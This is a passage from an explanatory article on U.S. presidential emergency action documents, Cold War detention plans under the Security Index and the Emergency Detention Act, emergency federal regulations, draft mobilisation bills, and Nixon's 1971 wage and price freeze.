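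These are mostly arguments against telling the public, and they are much weaker against telling a few members of Congress. The Brennan Center points out that the executive branch must report even its most sensitive covert operations to at least some members, while no such rule applies to PEADs. It found no evidence that any committee has ever seen them or that the Bush administration consulted Congress during its review. Congress knows the documents exist because the department described them in a request for money. In 1983, the Reagan administration briefed a House subcommittee on its draft emergency legislation, so some consultation has been possible.

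PEADs are classified Secret, a level below Top Secret, and Congress handles papers at both levels. Since a PEAD loses its classification once signed, the government seems to be worried about giving an enemy advance warning. That concern would justify hiding a planned arrest or a relocation site, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a legal theory, such as a claim that the president alone can suspend habeas corpus.

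Disclosing the PEADs to Congress could help a future president claim that Congress had consented to them by its silence, a drawback that supporters of disclosure don't often discuss. A president can't easily make that claim today, because Congress has apparently never read them. But if a committee received all 56 drafts and did nothing for ten years, a future president's lawyers might say that Congress had accepted them. The argument would be weak, because an unused draft is not a practice, but the committee would still be wise to put its objections in writing.

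### The disclosure bills

In March 2020 President Trump told reporters that he had "the right to do a lot of things that people don't even know about." That July Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a bill that dealt only with the disclosure of PEADs. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Michael Bennet joined him. Senator Tom Udall later became a sponsor.

According to LegiList's summary, *Restraint of Executive In Governing Nation Act of 2020* (2020), this bill, usually called the REIGN Act, would have required the president to give Congress every new or revised document within 30 days after the approval process ended. Existing documents would have been due within 15 days of the law's enactment. The Senate referred the bill to its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where it died, according to LegiScan's *REIGN Act of 2020* (2020).

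Later sponsors put the idea into larger bills. It appeared in 2020 as section 533 of a Senate bill, S. 4880 (U.S. Congress, 2020). By 2022 it was in both the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act and the Protecting Our Democracy Act, a long package of limits on presidential power. The House passed the Protecting Our Democracy Act in December 2021, but the Senate never voted on it.

In September 2025 the provision appeared in the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), next to a section on the president's war powers under the Communications Act. The pairing makes sense given what the Bush papers revealed about the communications drafts. The same month Senator Adam Schiff introduced a new Senate version of the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2025). Representative Jamie Raskin introduced the House version, H.R. 8831, the *Protecting Our Democracy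 Act* (2026), on May 14, 2026, with more than ninety cosponsors, and the House referred it to nine committees.

| Bill | Introduced or published | What it provides on PEADs | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REIGN Act, S. 4279 | July 2020 | New documents to Congress within 30 days of approval, existing ones within 15 days of enactment | Died in committee |
| S. 4880 | Late 2020 | Disclosure to Congress (section 533) | Not enacted |
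| National Security Reforms and Accountability Act, H.R. 5410 | September 2021 | Includes the REIGN Act's provisions | Died in committee |
| Protecting Our Democracy Act, 2021 version | 2021 | Includes the REIGN Act's provisions | Passed the House only |
| National Emergencies Reform Act, H.R. 3908 | 2025 | Disclosure to the relevant committees | Not enacted |
| Congressional Power of the Purse Act | September 2025 | Disclosure to Congress (section 322) | Not enacted |
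| Protecting Our Democracy Act, S. 2838 | September 2025 | Disclosure to Congress (section 2263) | Referred to committee |
| Protecting Our Democracy Act, H.R. 8831 | May 2026 | Disclosure to Congress (section 2263) | Referred to nine committees |

Including the provision in a large package led to its only success, the House vote of 2021, but may also have made it harder to enact. A senator who wants to see the PEADs might still oppose the rest of H.R. 8831, which also covers whistleblowers, the Justice Department and foreign interference in elections. H.R. 8831 and S. 2838 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

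The strongest objection to disclosure is that it could reveal sensitive details and slow emergency action. Congress.wiki's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) lists both among the possible drawbacks of H.R. 3908, a broader bill on emergency powers. Speed seems the lesser concern. The REIGN Act would not have delayed the signing of an order, because its deadlines started when a draft was approved in peacetime. For the same reason, it would have done little about an order that a president's staff wrote and the president signed on the same day.

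### The warnings of 2026

Several former officials warned in 2026 that President Trump might use PEADs to keep his party in control of Congress after the November midterm elections. The best known are Mark Medish, a member of Clinton's National Security Council staff, and Joel McCleary, a White House aide under Carter. Medish and McCleary (2026) argued in *It's the Power, Stupid*, published on August 17, that the central aim of Trump's presidency was to expand unchecked presidential power.

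They explained their fears in more detail to the journalist Sasha Abramsky (2026) in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*. They thought Trump might declare a national emergency around the election, try to stop the counting of votes or seize ballot boxes, and turn to the PEADs if everything else failed. He could then order opponents detained and try to silence critics. Medish called these "extreme scenarios", though he thought it naive to dismiss them.

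This is an opinion about what one president might do, and it depends partly on guesses about what the drafts contain. McCleary spoke of "a pretty firm belief that detention is strongly in these PEADs". He left the White House no later than 1981, before the Office of Legal Counsel prepared the current series. The best public evidence for his belief is still the line in the June 2008 memorandum about a Supreme Court opinion.

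Abramsky goes further and calls PEADs "by definition, extra-constitutional". That is hard to accept for all 56, since the Office of Legal Counsel checks the drafts against current law and at least one relies on a statute. He also writes that people with access to PEADs may not even acknowledge that they exist, but the Justice Department has acknowledged them in a public budget request.

Others gave similar warnings. The Nation (2026) reported in June on a paper by two retired Democratic politicians, Tim Wirth and Richard Gephardt, who thought Trump was capable of trying to activate the documents if he faced a heavy defeat. In April, Jonathan Winer (2026), a former State Department official, had described a scenario in *Emergency Planning* in which Trump disputed the results, protests spread, and he declared that the unrest threatened the functioning of government. Winer proposed that state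 attorneys general draft lawsuits before the election, much as PEADs are drafted in advance, and file them as soon as federal agents moved.

Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, was more hopeful. She agreed that Trump might declare an emergency and use it against the election, but she expected the courts to strike down plainly unconstitutional orders quickly. In four cases, including one on tariffs, the Supreme Court had ruled that the laws Trump relied on during a declared emergency did not give him the powers he claimed. The justices never had to decide whether the emergency was real.

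Medish answered that courts have great difficulty stopping a national security action "in real time". The two disagree mainly about speed, and the steel seizure of 1952, which the Supreme Court stopped in less than eight weeks, partly supports each side. A new Congress meets about two months after an election, so a ruling at that pace would come just in time to affect who took their seats, but anyone arrested on the first day would have spent those weeks in detention.

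No president is known to have used a PEAD. The Brennan Center wrote in 2022 that no president had ever deployed one, and Winer wrote the same in April 2026. By early December, no public evidence had emerged of a later use, either before or after the November election.

A signed PEAD would be unclassified, and federal law requires the government to publish most executive orders and proclamations, so a president would have difficulty hiding the use of one. Partial use would be much harder to detect, because a president's staff could copy a few paragraphs from a PEAD into an ordinary executive order, and readers without access to the drafts could not tell where the wording came from.

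## The Justice Department's secret detention plan and the Emergency Detention Act of 1950

When Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act in 1950, the Justice Department already had secret drafts for the mass detention of suspected subversives in an emergency. It kept them in a file called the Attorney General's Portfolio. The Act offered a narrower detention power with hearings and appeals, and the department told the FBI to carry on with the Portfolio anyway.

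Most of the evidence comes from the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the third book of the Senate committee's final report (Senate Report 94-755). Some comes from FBI papers that emerged in lawsuits, including a memorandum that federal judge Oberdorfer attached to his opinion in *Hobson v. Brennan* (1986).

### The Security Index

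The detention plan depended on a list of names. In November 1939, the FBI began compiling a list of people it thought too dangerous to leave free in wartime. After five months of argument, Attorney General Robert Jackson, who later wrote the concurring opinion in the steel seizure case, made the bureau share its files with department lawyers. His successor, Francis Biddle, ordered an end to the list in 1943. He found no statutory authority for a detention list of citizens, and thought it "impractical, unwise, and dangerous" to rate in the abstract how dangerous a person was.

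J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, kept the list and renamed it the Security Index. He told his field offices never to mention it in investigative reports, and apparently never told Biddle about it. In March 1946 he told a new attorney general, Tom Clark, that the Index existed, but not that it dated from Biddle's order.

By 1949 a person could qualify for the Index by showing sympathy with the Communist Party or a similar group and meeting one other condition, such as training in the organisation or a job in a vital industry. In July 1950 the Index held 11,930 names. More than 11,500 of them were American citizens and only 296 were known to be aliens, so the government's wartime power to intern enemy aliens would have applied to few of them.

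### The Portfolio

D. M. Ladd, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, recognised in 1946 that the hardest part of arresting citizens in a crisis would be finding a law that allowed it. The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, but prosecutors using it might have to prove that each party member knew of such an aim. Justice Department lawyers concluded that the available options were martial law or suspending habeas corpus. Hoover said more than once that he wanted to ask Congress for a statute instead.

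Somebody in the department replied to him in an unsigned memorandum around the end of 1947 that asking for legislation would only start "a loud and acrimonious discussion". According to the memorandum, the president could suspend habeas corpus by proclamation and let Congress ratify the suspension afterwards. If Congress could not meet, the situation would be so desperate that nobody would question the president. The memorandum added that the government would also need "sufficient courage to withstand the courts".

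The department collected its draft proclamations and orders in the Portfolio and gave the FBI copies on August 3, 1948. Only three copies existed, two at the FBI and one with the attorney general. In February 1949 Clark and the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, agreed that the attorney general would be responsible for detaining civilians and that the FBI would make the arrests.

The main proclamation would have suspended habeas corpus and authorised arrests, searches and the seizure of property. According to a June 1958 memorandum in the FBI's file on emergency documents, the president's signature would have allowed agents to arrest everyone on the Security Index under a single master warrant. The memorandum also shows that the Portfolio's text was by then identical to A1-8, one of the first PEADs that President Eisenhower approved. The PEAD planners had therefore either adopted the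 Justice Department's proclamation or shared a later version of it.

### The Act and the Portfolio compared

Congress enacted the Emergency Detention Act as Title II of the Internal Security Act of 1950, over President Truman's veto. One of Truman's aides had argued that the president could safely veto the bill because the Justice Department could arrest the Communist Party's leaders under the Smith Act and ask for bail so high that "they could not be sprung". The Church Committee found no indication that anyone had told Congress about the existing detention plans.

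| | Portfolio | Emergency Detention Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A presidential proclamation, which could come before an invasion or a war | The president's declaration of an internal security emergency, after an invasion, an insurrection or a declaration of war |
| Who could be detained | Everyone on the Security Index | A person who, on reasonable grounds, would probably commit or conspire in espionage or sabotage |
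| Warrants | One master warrant | A separate warrant for each person |
| Searches and seizures | Authorised | Apparently no provision |
| Hearing | The Church Committee describes no procedure. The 1949 agreement provided for holding people "pending further disposition" | A hearing after arrest before an officer appointed by the president, then review by an administrative board |
| Court review | Habeas corpus suspended | Appeal to a federal court of appeals, with habeas corpus still available |

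The Act was severe by ordinary standards, since it let the government detain people for what they would probably do. But it required some evidence about each person and gave that person a way to reach a court. Under the Portfolio, a mistaken entry on a secret list could have been enough to keep someone in detention.

### The instruction to disregard the Act

Soon after the Act passed, Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told Hoover to disregard it and "proceed with the program as previously outlined". Department officials accepted that the Act was "undoubtedly in conflict" with their plan, but called its provisions "unworkable". This account comes from an FBI memorandum, and the bureau had an interest in recording the conversation that way. But a later attorney general gave the same instruction in writing.

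In 1951 the Justice Department's lawyers proposed new standards for the Index that were closer to the Act. FBI officials objected that these would leave out people they considered dangerous, including some who had shown no recent subversive activity but might be "sleepers", and certain employees of the United Nations and foreign legations. After more than a year the department gave way. In 1952, the year of the steel seizure ruling, Attorney General James McGranery assured Hoover that the department intended "to proceed under the program as outlined in the Department's Portfolio".

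An FBI official had told Hoover that year why the bureau objected to the Act. Many of the 19,577 people then on the Index did not meet the Act's standard. The Act did not suspend habeas corpus, allow arrests when an invasion was only threatened, or appear to provide for searches. The bureau also thought individual warrants would take too long.

The complaint about warrants has some force, because typing nearly 20,000 of them after a nuclear attack would have taken time. But the FBI already had the names on punch cards, and clerks could have prepared the warrants in peacetime, just as lawyers had prepared the proclamations. Preparation would not have solved the problem with the Act's standard for detention. To meet it, the FBI would have had to drop people against whom it had too little evidence, and this was probably a more important reason for avoiding the law than any delay.

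Hoover had asked for legislation twice before 1950, so his bureau did not oppose a statute in principle, but it seems to have wanted one that approved its existing list.

The checks inside the executive branch were weak too. The department told the FBI that it lacked the staff to review every name, and that in an emergency agents should arrest everyone on the Index, "resolving any possible doubtful cases in favor of the Government". Its lawyers later began reviewing cases, partly because FBI officials feared accusations of "Police State tactics", but they never finished. In April 1953 Attorney General Herbert Brownell authorised the FBI to begin arrests and searches as soon as it learned of a major surprise attack on Washington. In that case, agents apparently would not have had to wait for the president to sign anything.

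The department's lawyers could not have reviewed everybody in any case, because the FBI hid a larger list from them, the Communist Index, which it renamed the Reserve Index in 1960. One section was for teachers, union organisers, writers, lawyers and others who might influence people in an emergency. In describing it, the FBI suggested the novelist Norman Mailer as a possible entry. Once agents had arrested those on the Security Index, the people in this section were to receive "priority consideration" for investigation or other action.

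The bureau also withheld the names of some suspected spies, because arresting them would have ruined its chances of penetrating Soviet networks. The department therefore did not receive the names of some of the people who best fit the Act's standard.

### Plan C and the 12,949 names

On April 19, 1956, the Office of Defense Mobilization briefed officials from across the government on Plan C, which was to take effect when war with the Soviet Union seemed imminent. According to MuckRock's *The top secret Cold War countermeasure*, which is based on FBI memoranda the news site obtained, the government would have declared martial law and immediately detained 12,949 people because of their ties to "subversive organizations." Officials would also have taken Soviet diplomats into protective custody and searched embassies for nuclear devices.

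The figure probably represents the whole Security Index at the time. The Index held 26,174 names at the end of 1954. The FBI tightened its criteria the next year, and by mid-1958 the total had fallen to 12,870, very close to the number in the memoranda. The FBI also kept the cards of people it had removed, in case it wanted to reconsider them in an all-out emergency, so more people were at risk than the Index listed.

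The government has not released Plan C, and an official ordered copies destroyed in July 1957. The memoranda describe arrests made when war only seemed likely. The Emergency Detention Act did not apply until an invasion, an insurrection or a declaration of war, so these arrests would have needed another legal basis, such as the Portfolio's proclamation. The planners' 1959 rule that Plan C must rest on existing law would have prevented them from detaining citizens before a war began, but no released paper shows whether they applied it to the arrests.

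### PEAD 6 and the priority lists of 1968

The government finally tied its secret draft to the public statute in 1968, after President Johnson's review of the PEADs. On April 30 of that year, the FBI official Charles Brennan quoted a passage from the new PEAD 6 in the memorandum attached to Oberdorfer's opinion. The passage directed the attorney general to detain people "pursuant to the provisions of the Emergency Detention Act" and repeated the Act's requirement of reasonable grounds to believe that a person would probably engage in espionage or sabotage.

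But the drafters broadened the test by defining espionage and sabotage to include terrorism, assassination and "any interference with or threat to" the survival and effective operation of national, state and local governments. Brennan called this an "all encompassing definition". A sit-in that closed a city hall might have counted. An executive order cannot broaden an act of Congress, so a person detained on one of the added grounds would have had a strong argument for release at the hearing or on appeal, if the government followed the Act's procedure.

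Because of this quotation, part of an approved PEAD has been public since 1986, which the Brennan Center's statement about declassification overlooks.

The FBI and the department agreed to add the new definition to the criteria for the Security Index, which then held over 10,000 names. Brennan wanted the Index to cover more of the New Left, as well as "racial militants" and black nationalists who did not belong to any revolutionary organisation. He proposed dividing it into three lists. Agents would first arrest between 750 and 1,000 leaders and others thought especially dangerous, to "lop off" the leadership of their groups. About 2,500 second-level figures would come next, followed by about 7,000 others, mostly rank-and-file members. The attorney general would have to authorise each round of arrests. Almost eighteen years after Congress passed the Act, the department had not finished the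 forms it would need to carry it out.

Arthur Waskow, a historian who took part in peaceful protests against the Vietnam War, was on the first list in 1969. He had no training in sabotage, espionage or guerrilla warfare, and did not work in a defence plant. He learned of the listing only when he saw his FBI file during *Hobson v. Brennan*, a lawsuit mainly about the bureau's covert efforts to disrupt protest groups. In 1986 Judge Oberdorfer awarded him $8,000 in compensation, including $4,000 for the distress and humiliation of finding his name on the list. Oberdorfer saw "no basis for targeting for detention peaceful citizens" because of their political statements and actions, though he did not decide whether the government could lawfully plan to detain spies and saboteurs.

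People on the Index could suffer even though no attorney general ever ordered the arrests. *Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General of US* (1986), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how FBI agents kept the addresses of a small Trotskyist party's members up to date by interviewing their landlords and employers every 45 days. The court inferred that the FBI intended these visits to cause trouble for the members, or at least knew they would.

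### Repeal in 1971 and the end of the lists

Congress repealed the Emergency Detention Act on September 25, 1971, through a law now known as the Non-Detention Act, which also bars the United States from imprisoning or detaining a citizen except under an act of Congress. After the repeal, there was again no statute authorising a detention list of citizens, as Biddle had objected in 1943.

The FBI nevertheless rebuilt the Security Index, with the Justice Department's consent, as a broader list called the Administrative Index, or ADEX. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, officials in both agencies thought that such a list would still be useful in a war or a widespread civil disturbance. The list included Richard Pollock, who had been a student journalist and an antiwar organiser. The FBI described him as potentially dangerous because of his "background,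 emotional instability or activity in groups" hostile to the United States, although nothing in the court record showed that the bureau had marked him for arrest. The FBI discontinued ADEX in 1976.

After the repeal, PEAD 6, as approved in 1968, cited a statute that no longer existed. It is unknown what the department did with the document. PEAD 5, on enemy aliens, could remain in the files because the Non-Detention Act protects only citizens. If the habeas corpus document that lawyers were revising in 2008 provided for detaining citizens, another act of Congress would have had to authorize the detention.

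## Regulations and bills drafted for the aftermath of nuclear war

Besides the president's orders, the U.S. government prepared regulations for federal agencies to use and bills for Congress to pass after a nuclear attack. Many of these texts are now public, unlike the modern PEADs.

*The National Plan for Emergency Preparedness* (1964), a 75-cent public handbook from the Office of Emergency Planning, explains why officials drafted so early. They expected the first targets of a missile attack to get no more than 15 minutes' warning, and even a rough estimate of the national damage might take several days. There would be no time to mobilise, so the plans had to be complete beforehand.

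### The 1956 law and the emergency code

Federal agencies must normally publish new regulations in the Federal Register. Public Law 84-619, which President Eisenhower approved on June 25, 1956, let a president suspend that requirement if an enemy attacked the continental United States or threatened to. The president then had to tell the public about new rules in another way, as far as conditions allowed. The law dealt only with publication, so an agency still needed separate legal authority to regulate banks, housing or the mail.

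In February 1963 President Kennedy ordered the General Services Administration, which then handled the Federal Register, to prepare a decentralised emergency version. The agency issued the first edition of the Code of Emergency Federal Regulations on July 1, 1965. Jason Lefkowitz's *A well-regulated apocalypse* treats Kennedy's order as the executive branch's first step under the 1956 law, but in 1959 Plan D-Minus had already included an order for a substitute Register.

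According to the Code's introduction, its rules would "amend and supplement existing law" as far as the emergency required. But the National Archives says in *Code of Emergency Federal Regulations (CEFR)* that the rules did not supersede existing law. This description is safer because an agency cannot change a statute by regulation unless Congress has authorized it to.

### Banks

Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson signed Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1 on January 10, 1961, ten days before he left office. It needed no further signature and would have taken effect immediately after an attack.

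Banks had to open for their usual hours unless the area was unsafe or they had lost essential staff or premises. A branch could operate without its head office. Customers could withdraw cash only for purposes that normally required cash, and a bank could refuse even those withdrawals if it was running short of cash. Banks had to hold back cheques of $1,000 or more until the federal government authorised their release, and they could give almost no credit except for the war effort.

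The limits on cash would have helped prevent a run on the surviving banks. Large cheques were to be held probably because the banks they were drawn on might no longer exist. Other rules allowed some fraud and bad debt to keep money moving. For example, Federal Reserve banks could lend on an unsecured promissory note, and a rule added in 1969 required them to pay Treasury cheques without checking the signatures.

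The regulation's legal basis was the Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917, but in 1977 Congress limited the relevant power to wartime. Government lawyers reviewed emergency drafts in a survey dated December 31, 1982, now in the Reagan Library's mobilisation folder *WHORM Subject File Code* (2026). They thought a president might still be able to use the power after an attack, even if Congress had not declared war. But the Treasury also had two draft banking regulations from 1963 for emergencies short of war, and the lawyers advised revising both.

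### The mail

After a nuclear attack, the Post Office would have accepted only ordinary letters of up to eight ounces and delivered them free. Registered mail, certified mail and cash-on-delivery parcels would have stopped. Government mail, shipments of money by banks, and medical supplies were exempt.

The person in charge of each post office could "take any action the emergency demands" to keep the mail moving. From the fifth day after an attack, postmasters in devastated areas could spend up to $10,000 on contracts to keep equipment running. In Alaska, Hawaii and overseas territories, postal officials could destroy stamps and currency if the military thought it necessary, but they were to keep an inventory if possible.

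The postal chapter also assigned offices to censor mail crossing the border if the president issued a censorship order. Plan D-Minus contained a draft of such an order. Postmasters had separate instructions, outside the Code, on how to censor the mail, so the Code alone did not show what officials would remove from letters.

### The housing agency's five orders

The chapter for the Housing and Home Finance Agency included five orders that needed only a date and the administrator's signature. If the administrator was dead or missing, an acting administrator could sign.

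One order suspended nonessential programmes. Another opened federally owned housing to refugees, except housing belonging to the military, the Atomic Energy Commission and similar agencies. A third let officials sign contracts without following the usual procedures.

The other two orders went much further. One let officials requisition supplies, equipment and real estate to house displaced people and workers in essential industries. The other let them spend money on the agency's behalf and, when the available funds ran out, "pledge the credit of the United States." The Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow on that credit, so the second order would have needed a clear grant of authority from Congress. Its powers extended far down the hierarchy, to leaders of the agency's emergency field service, who were to run nine regions if they lost contact with Washington.

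The housing orders date from 1959 to 1965. In 1971 the General Services Administration added a requisition procedure to the Code. Officials taking real estate had to give the owner a form called an Order of Taking and offer fair compensation as soon as practicable. An owner who thought the offer too low could appeal, but only to a board or official the requisitioning authority had chosen. Military commanders and civil defence staff were exempt from the procedure when carrying out their missions.

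### Empty chapters and the end of the Code

The first edition had 21 chapters, beginning with the president and ending with the Railroad Retirement Board, which runs pensions for railway workers. Most were empty, and Lefkowitz describes rules from only eight agencies. The Railroad Retirement Board had finished its chapter in 1964, while the Department of Agriculture had no rules in the Code until March 1977. Those rules limited each person to three pounds of boneless meat, six eggs and half a pound of sugar a week, but set no limit on milk.

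An agency whose chapter was empty may still have had plans. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization had attached a Federal Food Plan to Plan D-Minus in 1959. The president's chapter may have been empty because his drafts were in the separate Emergency File.

Lefkowitz's *Presenting a bit of history* describes the Code as a loose-leaf binder sent only to the agencies its contents affected. Officials updated it by sending out replacement pages. The first numbered set came in October 1968, and the latest in the National Archives is Change No. 14, dated February 20, 1981.

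It is unclear when the Code lapsed. Lefkowitz says the government maintained it for nearly three decades, which would mean until the early 1990s, but the updates cover less than sixteen years. Most likely, agencies stopped revising the binders but never formally withdrew them.

Lefkowitz calls the Code secret and says that the government declassified its existence in the 1990s. But the 1982 survey marks its paragraph on Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1 as unclassified, so perhaps not every rule in the Code was secret. William S. Hein & Co. published a commercial reprint, *Code of Emergency Federal Regulations*, in 2004, and Lefkowitz put the whole text online for free in 2016.

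### The file of draft bills

In 1972 the Office of Emergency Preparedness compiled a file of draft emergency measures that officials called "Other than Plan D". Plan D covered a nuclear attack on the United States, and this file was for a conventional war or another national emergency. The Reagan Library survey compares the file to a recipe book from which officials could choose statutes, regulations and orders.

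The file included a declaration of war with blanks to fill in and a bill to let the Treasury secretary change the size or design of coins. Another bill waived interest on late income tax for people whose cities were destroyed by a nuclear attack, so the two sets of drafts were not strictly separate.

Some of the draft orders relied on laws that had lapsed by 1982. One would have frozen wages and prices for 90 days under a statute that lapsed in 1974. Another relied on a credit law that had lapsed six months before the survey.

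### The Defense Resources Act

The most ambitious text in the file was the draft Defense Resources Act of November 1972, a bill to let the president "mobilize fully the Nation's resources". It resembles the War Resources Act from Plan D-Minus and may descend from it. On March 2, 1983, Reagan administration officials described the bill to the House Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization at a briefing on the Defense Production Act.

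The bill would have taken effect once Congress enacted it, without the president needing to declare an emergency. The table combines the 1972 draft with amendments that a working group of officials proposed in January 1984.

| Subject | What the president could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Plant seizure | Take over industrial plants | Compensation for the owners |
| Prices, wages and rents (Title VII) | Freeze them, and ration consumer goods | The 1972 draft required controls on prices and wages together |
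| Credit (Title VIII) | Set the size and terms of loans | Existing credit commitments could be exempt |
| Labour disputes (Title IX) | Appoint boards to set wages and hours | Boards had to follow existing labour law as far as practicable |
| Censorship (Title X) | Censor communications entering or leaving the country | No censorship of domestic news |
| Federal finance (Title XI) | Move money between agencies and borrow without a debt limit | Congress could take back control through its spending acts |

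The 1984 amendments mostly gave the president more freedom. Under the 1972 draft, he had to find that inflation required immediate action before imposing a freeze. The working group, whose proposals are also in the Reagan Library folder, moved that finding into the bill itself, so that Congress would make it by passing the law. The group also removed the requirement that prices and wages be controlled together. Title VII had no end date of its own.

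The group's draft let a customer who had paid too much sue for $100 or three times the overcharge, whichever was greater. It let a court block a price regulation only in a final judgment, so a business challenging a price freeze would have had to obey the freeze until the case was over. In 1952, by contrast, the steel companies had won a preliminary injunction within weeks.

Title XI had a better safeguard. Emergency money for any government function would generally stop 30 days after Congress passed a spending act that covered that function or deliberately left it out.

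In July 1983 the working group also drafted a shorter fallback bill on prices and wages, for use when it was not "feasible" to submit the Defense Resources Act. The draft left blanks for the year and the size of the fines. The explanation in the Reagan Library folder gives no example of when submitting the Act would not be feasible, but an obvious possibility is that Congress would be unwilling to pass it.

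### What a request gains over a command

Congress could have amended the Defense Resources Act, passed only some of its titles or rejected it. Members who accepted price controls but not censorship could have struck out Title X. They could also have added an expiry date, which would have been much easier before the vote than after it, because a president can veto a repeal.

Passing the bill would also have strengthened a president's legal position. The Supreme Court upheld price and rent controls in 1944 because Congress had authorised them, and under Justice Jackson's scheme a president's legal position is strongest when Congress has authorised the action.

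Plan D provided for much the same controls without a vote. By May 1980 it contained 22 PEADs. PEAD-5 created an Office of Defense Resources, whose director was to freeze all prices, wages and rents immediately and stop most retail sales. (In 1976 PEAD-5 had been the order on enemy aliens, so officials had evidently renumbered the set.) The Defense Resources Act would have led to the same office, with an identical organisation chart. In 1982 the lawyers found no statute that allowed comprehensive price controls, so the Plan D version would presumably have relied on the president's constitutional powers.

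The second route weakens the argument that the bill would check the president. In September 1942 President Roosevelt told Congress that if it did not amend the price control law to his satisfaction, he would change the law himself. Congress complied. A president with PEAD-5 ready to sign could have made a similar threat, at least after an attack. In a lesser crisis the threat would have been much less credible, because the lawyers concluded that broad economic controls would then seem to need legislation.

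Members of Congress might also have passed whatever the executive sent them. In its report on the National Emergencies Act, a U.S. Senate committee (1976) complained that Congress had let the executive branch draft laws and "in large measure" make them. Still, a vote would have made members answerable for the result, and a long bill would have given them many clauses to bargain over.

An October 1983 paper in the Reagan Library folder warned that Congress might take too long to debate emergency tax bills and might not pass them. It cited the income tax surcharge of 1968, which had taken more than 18 months to get through Congress. That was a slow case, however, and the country was not under attack. Members would surely have moved faster after an invasion.

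After a nuclear attack, Congress might not have been able to meet. The Constitution requires a majority of each house to be present to do business, and only an election can replace a dead representative. Members who reached a meeting place would have known too little about the damage to rewrite a rationing scheme, but they could have limited the law to 90 days without that knowledge.

A draft bill is most useful in emergencies that leave Congress intact, and planners broadly divided their files on that basis. Congress could properly deliberate on a bill for nuclear attack only by debating it in peacetime. The 1983 briefing gave Congress an opportunity to do so, but Congress never enacted the Defense Resources Act.

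## Standby controls on wages, prices and energy

In 1970 Congress passed the Economic Stabilization Act, which let the president issue whatever orders he thought appropriate to stabilise prices, rents, wages and salaries. He had not asked for this power. The Act was public and short, and he could use it without declaring an emergency.

President Richard Nixon did not want this power. In June 1970 he had promised not to take the country "down the road of wage and price controls". He explained in his *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (1970) that he signed the bill that August only because it also extended that act. He thought such controls suited only an "extreme emergency such as all-out war". He added that if Congress believed the economy needed them, it should make them mandatory itself, which the House had just voted 270 to 11 against doing.

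### Why Congress passed the 1970 Act

Prices rose at an annual rate of about 6 percent in the first half of 1970. Wright Patman, the Texas Democrat who managed the bill in the House, called the new power a "shotgun in the corner." According to the Congressional Record (1970), he argued that nobody could predict when a president would need it and that passing the bill would itself discourage companies from raising prices.

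Republicans pointed out gaps in the bill. H. R. Gross of Iowa said he could find no requirement that the president first declare any kind of emergency. Benjamin Blackburn of Georgia noted that the bill provided no money, which made it "an unloaded shotgun". Patman replied that a president who wanted controls would send Congress a message asking for the funds and an implementing law.

Party politics also played a part. Time described the Act as part of a "cat-and-mouse game" between Congress and President Nixon, and Financial History (2021) says that the Democrats meant to embarrass him, which Patman denied. Congress gave up little by granting the power and could then more easily blame Nixon for inflation, so members had a reason to vote for the bill whatever they thought of controls. But Patman also predicted that Nixon would use the power if he decided he needed it, and Nixon used it about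 a year later.

Congress granted the power only for short periods. The Act first ran for about six months, and two extensions were even shorter. In May 1971 the administration asked for two more years, but Congress set the Act to expire on April 30, 1972. Before that request, Nixon had used the Act once, in March 1971, to limit wage increases in construction. Congress responded by barring controls on a single industry unless the president found that its wages or prices had risen disproportionately. Short time limits make such corrections easier, because a president who wants a power renewed has a reason to accept new limits on it.

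### The freeze of August 1971

According to PBS, Nixon was still telling his advisers at the end of June 1971 that he would rely on "jawboning", meaning public pressure on companies and unions. In July, Treasury official Murray Weidenbaum began working out the details of a wage and price freeze. Time's *The Economy* reported that few of the staff involved knew the freeze might be more than a contingency plan.

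On Friday, August 13, Nixon took his senior advisers to Camp David and told them to make no calls except to get information. The *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* (1971), the diary of his chief of staff, describes the afternoon. The advisers were unsure what the Act said. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it expired the following May, which was nearly right. George Shultz, the budget director, thought they had two years, a period Congress had refused to grant. When asked about the penalties, Shultz guessed fines and jail, but the order that followed mentioned only fines and injunctions.

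Nixon planned to announce the freeze on Monday night, but Burns argued for Sunday, to get ahead of bad news on Monday. Nixon objected that a Sunday speech would look like a response to a crisis, but by that evening he had changed his mind. He announced the freeze on Sunday, August 15, exactly a year after the Act became law.

*Executive Order 11615* (1971), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, barred everyone for 90 days from charging or paying more than the highest level at which they had done a substantial amount of business in the 30 days before August 15. Raw agricultural products were exempt. A violation could bring a $5,000 fine. The order also created a Cost of Living Council, delegated the president's powers to it and paid for it with Treasury funds, so Nixon did not have to wait for the implementing law and money that Patman had described to the House.

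The job of running the freeze went to the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which had about 300 employees and mostly handled natural disasters and war planning. Time reported that its director was on his ranch near Denver when the White House called.

The official account, in the Economic Report of the President's *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act* (1972), defends the lack of preparation. It argues that setting up an organisation beforehand might have revealed the plan, and companies and unions would then have rushed to raise prices and wages before controls began. The argument is strong, but it mainly justifies keeping the date of the freeze secret. Congress had openly debated the legal power to impose controls a year earlier, and Nixon still surprised the country.

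A standby law can also reduce the reward for raising prices early. The 1970 Act let the president freeze prices and wages at levels as low as those of May 25, 1970, so he could have cancelled increases that companies made in anticipation of a freeze. Nixon instead based the limits on the 30 days before his freeze. Undoing more than a year of pay rises would have been harsh and probably very hard to administer.

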